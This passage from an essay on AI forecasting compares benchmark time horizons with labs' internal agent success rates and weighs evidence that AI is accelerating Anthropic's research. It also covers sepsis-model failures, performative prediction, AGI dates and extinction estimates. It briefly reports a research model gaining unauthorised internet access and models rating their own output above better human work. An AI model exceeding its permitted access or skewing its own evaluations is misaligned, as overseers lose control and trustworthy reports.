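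The benchmark side of this comparison is Naam's estimate, made by converting models' scores on Epoch's index into METR's hours. The estimate for the best model available on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the companies' internal 80% horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and the OpenAI figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI's number is the share of tasks its researchers gave to AI agents that the agents finished without anyone stepping in, which is quite different from what METR measures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives this share for two groups of tasks, sorted by how long they would take a person. The upper half of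 the table below shows the shares, and the lower half shows the time horizons they imply. To calculate the horizons, I assume that success falls with task length along the kind of S-shaped curve METR uses, and I place each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
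| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The implied 80% horizon is rough, because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the data, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes and fits his claim that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. In the same data, the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent rates. The agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but hardly any better at finishing short ones nearly every time. So whether progress on real work is keeping pace with the benchmarks depends on how much reliability the work requires.

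OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period, so part of the growth may come from what researchers chose to delegate. The effect could be large because success varies so much by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks went from 30% of the total to 70%, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 63% with no improvement in the agents.

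Anthropic publishes a third kind of number, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Because it is a share of work, weighted by human working time, it can't be converted into either of the other two measures. It also relies partly on ratings that Claude generated, which is a concern because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

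### Three replies to Naam, and a fourth

Naam lists three of the critics' objections. The first is that Epoch's index may not be the right measure to convert into hours, because it combines many skills and OpenAI's models are stronger in mathematics than in programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index but 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Converting from the overall index would therefore overstate how well OpenAI's agents program, though the two-point difference probably explains only a small part of the 33-fold gap. Using a measured time horizon instead of an estimated one makes a bigger difference. In May, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

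Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case OpenAI's data describe weaker systems than the best available. This could help explain why the ratio for the best model (133) is four times the ratio for matched models (33). It can't explain the 33, because Naam calculated that ratio by comparing OpenAI's data with estimates for the corresponding models. Naam urges Anthropic to publish comparable figures, which could settle the matter.

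The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone, for example because the files are missing or the idea doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Suppose that 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's data are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Counting only the possible tasks would raise October's success rates from 46% and 35% to 54% and 41%, the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 33, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to about 3.5. Impossible tasks would therefore explain a factor of two in the 80% horizon, and a larger share of them would explain more.

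The units also differ. METR times professionals who are new to a project, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the project and its code. The same task could therefore count as 40 hours on METR's scale and 16 on one based on the researcher's time.

Together, these objections could remove most of the 33-fold gap at 80% success, but probably not all of it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Epoch's results, which don't rely on hours, also suggest that some gap would remain.

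### Adjusting a forecast for the gap

Suppose someone reads that METR's 50% time horizon has reached a work week and wants to know when AI agents will do a week of a researcher's work. The first step is to name the quantity they want to forecast. It could be the task length at which agents complete, without anyone stepping in, half the tasks that researchers at a leading AI company give them. Agents that reached a week on this measure would still be far from replacing the researcher, which would need its own forecast.

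The next step is to *find a place where someone measured the real quantity beside the proxy*. For this question, the best available comparison is METR's figure of about 40 hours in November against roughly 2.2 hours in OpenAI's October data, an 18-fold gap. If the question were how much research speeds up with better models, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) would be a closer source. In that pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure.

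The last step is to *widen the forecast by the gap*. An 18-fold gap is 4.2 doublings. Those would take 15 months if the internal horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest series, 21 months at the five-month rate implied by OpenAI's data, and 29 months at the long-run rate of seven months. Agents at OpenAI would then reach the week-long mark between early 2028 and the spring of 2029, instead of having already reached it.

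The range should be even wider because the gap may change. The date could come sooner if developers learn to train AI on work that is hard to check, or later than 2029 if the mix of delegated tasks produced much of the recent growth. If nobody has measured the real quantity, as with most work outside software, the forecaster has no basis for a date and should forecast only the benchmark.

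## Ask whether the process will change, or react to the forecast

Even a forecast that allows for the gap between benchmarks and real work assumes that the process behind past AI progress will continue. Skeptics have two reasons to doubt this. A model trained in one setting may fail in another, and a forecast may change the outcome it describes. Both problems are well documented in predictions about individuals.

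### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells hospital records software, built a model that warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop it. Epic reported an AUC, the ranking measure used for recidivism tools, of between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies, with a combined sample of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. Since a coin toss scores 0.5, the model's advantage over chance was about half what Epic had reported.

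*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that a sepsis model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when the model could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. It had largely learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion. Hospitals differ in how quickly staff suspect sepsis and order tests, so a model that relies on those signs will probably perform worse at other hospitals.

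Time can have the same effect as a move. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses were getting too many. The sudden change in the mix of patients may have caused the excess. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that over a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so even accurate alerts could have overwhelmed the staff.

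Predictions lose less accuracy when the process changes more slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did for patients from the training period.

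Epic has since updated its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version at four health systems, but also many false alarms and large differences between institutions. It recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

Since AI forecasters can't run that test on future years, they can only look for signs that the process behind the past data is changing. The most important change would be AI systems speeding up AI research, because people did nearly all the research behind the older part of every trend line.

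### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out how far this had gone. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

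The main public evidence is a chart of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

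METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it. METR's opinion still deserves more weight than an outsider's reading of the chart, because METR saw the redacted evidence.

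If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of AI progress comes from more training compute, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at around 10 times.

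Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but self-reports may be too high. Kwa (2026), also at METR, notes that Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. A factor a little above 2 would be too small to double progress by Cotra's reasoning, so whether AI is the main cause depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

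### Other readings of the same chart

Part of the acceleration could be a single jump. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of its other models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at that point, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. The public models alone could even support a jump with no change of pace, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. The scores have wide error bars, though, and dprkay does not rule out that the pattern is noise.

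A second reading is that Anthropic caught up late with something its competitors had already done. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that nearly all of the industry's roughly twofold speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it did by about the same amount in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, for the same reason, and the industry's pace did not double a second time.

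An industry's growth rate can also rise when no company has changed its own pace. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

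The third reading concerns computing for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing as well. Under this formula, doubling software progress through labor alone takes 3.5 times as much labor (2^(1/0.55)). If computing grows at the same rate as labor, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. But he infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a figure for its actual spending.

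These disagreements matter little for a forecast a few months ahead, because under most of the readings the index keeps rising faster than it did before late 2025, but they matter a great deal for a forecast two years ahead. If AI is causing the speed-up, better models will speed up research further and the pace can keep increasing. If the speed-up came from Anthropic adopting reasoning methods late, the pace should stay at its new level. If the cause is more computing power, the acceleration will last only as long as the company can keep buying more of it.

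### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, based its new forecast on METR's own interpretation. In August, its model of AI progress gave less than a 4% chance, even for its most aggressive forecaster, that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now infer a 1.7-times speed-up from METR's report, which is about what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

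The forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027. Their methods give different dates:

- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gives a median of February 2027.
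- A simpler version of that model gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because all four depend on recent data from Anthropic. Some also depend directly on METR's estimate, so an error in that estimate would move several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and acknowledge the modeling may contain errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusion. Cotra's overshoot in March is a reason to be cautious about large revisions made within days of a surprise.

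Still, the update clearly shows how a change in the process makes a forecast less accurate. The model already included AI speeding up research, but its forecasters had expected a smaller effect by this date. The sepsis model had a similar weakness because its score did not show when the relationships it relied on had changed.

### When a score changes what happens

Suppose a risk score gives a mother a 40% chance of eviction, and the city responds by paying two months of her rent, so she keeps her home. The score now looks too high in the records, although it may be the reason she was not evicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they aim to predict.

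A prediction can also make itself come true. If a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, the higher payments make default more likely. Traffic forecasts usually have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid roads that are expected to be congested.

Retraining a model on new records doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Imagine 100 families with a 40% risk of eviction if nobody helps them, and a city that gives more help to families with higher scores, so that

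actual risk = 40% − half of the predicted risk

A score of 40% brings the actual risk down to 20%. If an analyst retrains the model on those records, it will give similar families a score of 20%. The city then helps less, and the risk rises to 30%. With further retraining, the score moves to 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settles at about 26.7%, where it matches the actual risk. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes do not respond too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. If each percentage point of predicted risk removed 1.5 points of actual risk in this example, the swings would grow with every round.

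The accurate score is worse for the families. At the stable point, about 27 of the 100 lose their homes, compared with 20 when the city used the inaccurate score of 40%. More generally, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however much the predictions influence the events, but are often undesirable.

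The economist Oskar Morgenstern held that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. A later review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes how three scholars replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect, provided that small changes in the forecast do not cause sudden jumps in the outcome. Morgenstern's objection doesn't rule out forecasting in principle, but in practice a forecaster has to know how people will respond, which is much harder for a technology than for a city with a fixed rule about rent.

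### Forecasts that help themselves come true

In technology, people's reactions to a forecast have often helped it come true. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. From the early 1990s until 2016, the chip industry also used his forecast, known as Moore's law, as a schedule. It published roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. A new generation needs new machines, materials and design software from many suppliers, each of which has to start work years ahead. The roadmaps let each supplier invest in the expectation that the others would be ready too.

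Nobody can say how much the roadmaps contributed, because there is no chip industry without them to compare. They also could not overcome physical limits, and progress became slower and more expensive in the 2010s. But they matter when drawing lessons from past technologies, because transistors are among the products in Farmer and Lafond's data, and part of the regularity of that trend may come from companies working to a common target. A trend that depends on coordination becomes less predictable when the coordination ends.

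AI forecasts can attract money in a similar way. The scaling laws of 2020 gave developers and investors a reason to expect that larger training runs would produce better models, and larger runs then produced some of the expected progress. As Todd notes, more revenue also means more money for compute. An expectation shared by the main investors can change the trend substantially, though a single blog post has little effect.

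A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. Lifland and colleagues published their dates partly to persuade people to slow down, and they call for an industry-wide pause. If they succeed, superhuman AI researchers won't arrive in 2027. They allow for this by making their forecast conditional on there being "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic similarly cautions that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

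### Shocks that a trend line cannot contain

Pauses, laws and shortages can affect several developers at once, so they are common shocks, which averaging does not remove. Their effects vary greatly in size. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an 11-day delay is a tenth of a doubling and leaves the time horizon about 7% lower than it would have been. That difference is too small to see on METR's chart, and the frontier keeps advancing anyway if a competitor is ahead. A long pause by every leading developer would have a much larger effect.

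New laws could have larger effects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress on frontier AI, none of which had become law as of December 4, 2026. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That could delay public releases while the abilities of unreleased models kept growing, so forecasters have to specify which of the two they are predicting. Another, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even quick passage would barely affect a forecast for 2027.

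A disruption to the chip supply could slow nearly every AI developer at once. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and a war or an earthquake there would hold back all the leading American developers. Chinese developers already face a shortage. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

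### Scenarios, breaks and a date to revise

A forecaster can handle such changes by *making separate forecasts for separate scenarios*. Suppose the question is what METR's 50% time horizon will be in November 2027, starting from about 40 hours. The probabilities below are invented to show the method:

| Scenario | Probability | Time horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rate continues (doubling every 3.6 months) | 50% | About 400 hours |
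| AI research speeds growth up by half (every 2.4 months) | 20% | About 1,300 hours |
| Long-run rate returns (every 7 months) | 20% | About 130 hours |
| Leading developers halt for six months, then the recent rate resumes | 10% | About 130 hours |

Ignoring the uncertainty within each scenario, the chance of a time horizon above 300 hours is 70%. If a law raised the chance of a six-month halt to, say, 50%, and the other scenarios kept their relative odds, the chance of exceeding 300 hours would drop to 39%. The forecaster would not have to change anything else. The last two rows give the same answer for different reasons, so a measured horizon of 130 hours would not show which scenario had happened. A good record of the forecast should therefore include the events that define each scenario as well as the final number.

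The next step is to *state what change would invalidate the forecast*. The January post *METR time horizons now 10x year* did this by tying its expected slowdown to reinforcement learning's share of computing. dprkay suggests that this share may already be too high to double again, and also watches what developers spend on AI use per researcher. At OpenAI, that spending seems to have doubled between July 10 and August 15, reaching $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile, and it can't keep growing that fast for long. Naming such limits makes a forecast easier to test than allowing for "unforeseen developments".

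Finally, the forecaster should *set a date to revise, and a rule for doing so*. The recent slope of Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year. If METR's ratio of 1.9 is right, the earlier slope was about 15. Over six months, the fast pace adds about 14 points and the old one about 8. A forecaster could decide now to check the index in May 2027, keep the fast rate if the gain is above 11 points, and otherwise move back toward the old one. The scores are noisy, so the rule should use several models instead of only the latest. Writing the rule in advance also helps the forecaster avoid revising only after a surprise.

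## Judge forecasts of single events: AGI dates, catastrophe and which company leads

Predicting which company will lead the AI industry next year, or whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, is more like predicting whether a particular family will be evicted than any other AI forecast is, because the outcome happens once and no other cases cancel the luck. The forecaster gets at most one answer, whereas someone forecasting a benchmark score gets a new reading every few weeks and can correct course. These forecasts can be even harder to judge than forecasts about families, because the organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge could score a team's forecasts on hundreds of families, but there is only one AI industry.

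### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Success in a market is hard to predict partly because people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured this effect in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times. Their experiment, Music Lab, had 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others, divided at random among eight "worlds", also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

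The worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and the same kind of people, so only chance could make them differ. The researchers could therefore observe irreducible error directly.

When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less so, in all eight worlds. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the people who chose without counts. Both effects were stronger in another version of the experiment that listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, because the songs that did best among people who chose without counts rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

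Salganik and colleagues suspect that this is why experts fail to pick hits, however much they know about music. They expect copying to matter more in real markets, which have advertising and reviews. Still, anyone who had watched seven of the worlds could have predicted that the eighth would have bigger hits than the group without counts, though it would have been hard to predict which songs they would be.

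### Which company leads

Investors and customers in AI copy one another too, and money buys computing power, so a small early lead could grow as it did for the songs. But businesses also change AI suppliers easily. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports data from Ramp, which handles company spending in the United States. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in May 2026, by 41% to 39%, but OpenAI was gaining on it again by August. Such switching weakens an early lead without making the next leader easier to predict.

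The answer also depends on what "leads" means. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 162 enterprises named the main platform they use to build AI agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Anthropic was third on this measure in the same month that it was first on another.

Thousands of businesses contribute to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, but 1% of them bring in 80% of it, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, and those businesses tend to move together. A forecast of market share therefore depends on a small number of linked decisions, and the other 99% of customers do little to average out the luck in those decisions.

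The technical lead is no steadier. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the chance of Google reaching the top of the industry again had fallen to zero. Google announced its first Gemini 4 model less than two months later, according to *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first on its index of nine tests on October 28. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows that OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of Google again by November 18.

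A forecast of zero is one of the few that a single event can refute. If SemiAnalysis had said 10%, Google's return would have been only weak evidence against the forecast, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. The forecast may also have changed the outcome. A DeepMind researcher said his team printed the article, kept it on their desks and were motivated by it, and that some of the problems it described had been real.

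While first place changed hands, the top score on the index rose from 59 to at least 61. The top score can be easier to predict than which company will hold it. If two developers are equally good, nobody can do better than a coin toss at naming the leader, but the best score still varies somewhat less than either developer's own, as in the earlier example of five developers. Someone who needs to know how capable AI will be in a year doesn't need to know which company will lead, but an investor in one of the companies does, and for the investor the Music Lab result is a serious warning.

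### Dates for AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means a system that can think as well as people can. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI in the spring of 2026, and Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their dates in November. Two founders of Google DeepMind have also given forecasts. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 in November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

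| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100. If it happens, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
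| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by that 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, since the medians may come from different experts.

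Forecasts of AGI dates differ partly because people define AGI differently. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expects "full AGI", which could also devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after the minimal kind, so one person with one view of progress can give two dates up to six years apart. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both said, or nearly said, in September 2026 that AGI was already here, without defining it, and that no generally accepted test exists. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) lists six different events that people may be forecasting, including machines taking over AI research, the first effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

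Different definitions don't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, though. An AI that automates all white-collar work would easily meet the panel's standard of ability. The panel's other conditions, about price, public availability and agreement among its members, might take a few more years to meet, but the project gives a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039. Some of the difference arises because the panel answered six months before METR published its findings about Anthropic, and the rest is disagreement about AI progress itself.

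Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, identifies the main point of dispute. The project expects an AI that excels at AI research to become superhuman at nearly everything else soon afterwards. Skeptics think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that can only come from the outside world. METR studied only research inside Anthropic, so its report can't settle this dispute.

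Tadepalli also doubts the pace. He earlier explained most of Anthropic's acceleration by assuming that AI makes each researcher seven times as fast. He now calculates that a company in that position would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its AI, a conclusion few of those researchers would believe. OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, and the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI asked about current AI versus an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever that model already contributed. Mowshowitz, who finds the METR report more persuasive than Tadepalli does, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

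### Dates that move

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved in both directions. While his group was writing *AI 2027*, his median for an explosive speed-up in AI progress went from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November he joined the rest of the group in expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These dates are for different milestones, so they don't form one series, but the shifts are large compared with the time remaining. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but when evidence regularly moves a date by a year or more, the stated range should be at least that wide.

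Kokotajlo's spring revision shows what such a date consists of. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the time horizon he thinks an AI needs, at 80% success, before it can replace programmers, from three years of human work to one. That threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, which is a third of the total shift. Anyone can check the doubling time against its past record, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the threshold, because no AI has yet replaced a company's programmers.

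A correct date would not prove much either. If thirty people each pick a different year from 2020 to 2049 and AGI arrives in one of those years, one of them will be exactly right. Legg has given 2028 as his median for decades, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, his forecast would be impressive mainly if his reasoning had also led him to predict other developments along the way. Company leaders have a short record of predicting such developments. Todd finds that over the last 18 months they were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is off by the same factor of one to three, the actual time would be two to nine years. That range is a guess, because a record of six-month predictions may not apply to longer ones.

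### The case against extinction probabilities

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using estimates of extinction risk in policy. They start with how people usually estimate risks, which is from a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. An insurer, for example, uses accidents among similar drivers. The choice of reference class is debatable even for political events. Greece's possible exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither provides any evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

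A tested theory can sometimes replace the missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid wiping out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects the growth of AI to human extinction.

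These forecasts have to rest on judgment, and judgments differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 12%, and another quarter gave less than 0.25%. Few participants changed their minds during the debates. If there were useful evidence on the question, months of argument should have brought the participants closer together.

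Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Election results would soon expose a bias among election forecasters, but there are no comparable results to check these estimates against.

### How many forecasts would expose a cautious forecaster?

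Narayanan and Kapoor make this last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor say the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

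Their figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes a difference in skill much harder to detect. One of them may get luckier questions, and that luck hides a tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, because they give identical answers whenever the true probability is above 1%.

Write q for the floor of 0.01 and p for an event's true probability. When p is below q, the exact forecaster's expected advantage on the question is approximately

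p × ln(p ÷ q) + q − p

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, this comes to q²/4, or 0.000025. The standard deviation of the advantage on one question is about q/2, or 0.005. After N questions the expected lead is N × q²/4, and luck typically moves it by √N × q/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead must be 1.645 times the luck:

√N = 1.645 × 2 ÷ q = 329, so N ≈ 108,000

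This calculation uses a bell curve, which is slightly too generous because the result depends on only a few rare events. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000, or roughly 100,000 under the Brier score. So the hundred million shrinks by a factor of several hundred, and the trillion by a factor of about ten million.

A tester could ask only 1,400 of the 140,000 questions, because the forecasters agree on the rest. The cautious forecaster gives each of the 1,400 a 1% chance and so expects 14 events, while the exact forecaster expects 7. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a larger error, saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. Detecting it would take about 300 independent questions, because if each event had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened.

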